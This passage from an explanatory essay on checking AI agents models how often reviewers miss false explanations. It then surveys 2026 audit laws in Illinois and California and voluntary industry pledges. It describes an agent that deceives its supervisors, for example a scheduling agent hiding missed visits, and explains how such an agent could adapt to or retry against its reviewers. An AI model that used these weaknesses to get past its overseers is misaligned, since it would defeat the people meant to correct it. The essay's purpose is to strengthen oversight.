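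0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%.

The team is nearly thirteen times worse even though each reviewer is as good as before, so nobody could detect the decline by testing the reviewers one at a time.

| Who checks | Chance that a false explanation gets through |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% |
| Three reviewers with independent errors | 0.8% |
| Three reviewers, when one explanation in ten fools everybody | 10.1% |
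| Ten reviewers, when one explanation in ten fools everybody | 10.0% |
| The same three, plus a phone call that misses half of all false explanations | 5.1% |

Adding seven reviewers barely lowers the team's error rate. The phone call halves it, even though the call misses half of the false explanations and a reviewer misses only a fifth, because the call's mistakes don't depend on how convincing the explanation is. A council with money for one more check should therefore choose one that fails for different reasons than the reviewers do, even if it fails more often.

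The rule for combining opinions matters too. If two approvals out of three were enough, even independent reviewers would let through 10.4% of false explanations. But if any reviewer can block an explanation, and each wrongly rejects 5% of true ones, the three together reject about 14% of true explanations. Managers will soon question whether the checking is necessary.

These figures also assume that the agent doesn't know which explanations work. If it can see which ones the reviewers accept, it can send more of that kind, and the one in ten may become nine in ten. Retries are just as dangerous, because an agent that could try a hundred different false explanations on the three independent reviewers would have about a 55% chance of getting at least one past all three. So the reviewers should keep their reasons from the agent where they can, and a rejected explanation should count against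 the next one.

Reviewers can be AI systems, but three AI checkers that run on the same model may all accept the same false explanation, and then they are little better than one. Companies, auditors and regulators that all rely on the same few models could have the same problem without noticing it.

### Outside checks in 2026

An outside auditor may fail for different reasons than a company's own staff, since she doesn't work with them and has no bonus at stake. Illinois has made such audits compulsory for the largest AI developers under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that independent third parties must audit developers' safety practices every year. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that legislators modelled the law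 on those in California and New York.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Tam's *United States* reports that the audits begin only in 2028. Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* adds that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who raise safety concerns. This protection could matter more than the audits in the first year, since an employee may notice a problem long before an auditor arrives.

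SB 315 addresses catastrophes, which CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause major property damage. A scheduling agent that hides missed visits falls far below that threshold. Even if an audit finds that a company follows its own safety rules, it may not show whether the company's system deceives the people who supervise it.

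California has started by regulating AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* covers two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register. Auditors may not have a financial interest that could affect their judgement, check their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter being audited at that company in the past twelve months. Companies don't have to be audited, but an audit can reduce their legal liability. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

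These independence rules cover auditors whom a company has paid or used to employ. An auditor with no such ties would satisfy all of them, even if a persuasive system had convinced them. Regulators could address this, for instance, by requiring auditors to collect some evidence without the system's help and to disclose how much of their reading an AI system did for them.

Some companies have promised closer scrutiny than any of these laws require. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who works inside a company all year can see much more than METR's three investigators could in six days. But she may also befriend the people she is checking, and she probably uses the company's own AI systems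 to search its records. Rotation makes more sense for her than for Ruth, since she could hand over to a colleague who has read the same files but has no friends at the company.

These pledges have no legal force, so a company could withdraw access just when an evaluator finds something serious. So far, Newsom's order only raises the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers at leading AI companies and of a government-verified "kill switch".

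The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump agreed with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia in September, is also voluntary. According to CBS News, it calls for each company to have an internal oversight team, independent external auditors, and a board committee that oversees the reports of both. This separation of duties is sensible on paper, but the company would choose the people at every stage, and nobody could sue it for ignoring them.

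Bipartisan bills in Congress that Tam describes would go further. They call for compulsory audits, incident reports, tests before release and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November 2026. That month Pritzker urged the incoming Democratic Congress to pass federal requirements for risk assessment, testing and monitoring. According to CBS News, it is uncertain whether Congress will act or whether Trump would sign such a law.

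Ruth's council doesn't have to wait for them. Tam advises businesses that use AI to review their contracts with developers, limit the systems' permissions, and make sure they can suspend any system that acts on its own. The council could demand access to the agent's full logs and the right to be told about incidents at other councils. If it kept some human schedulers, it could also suspend the agent for one unannounced day every few months to check whether they can still do the work without it.
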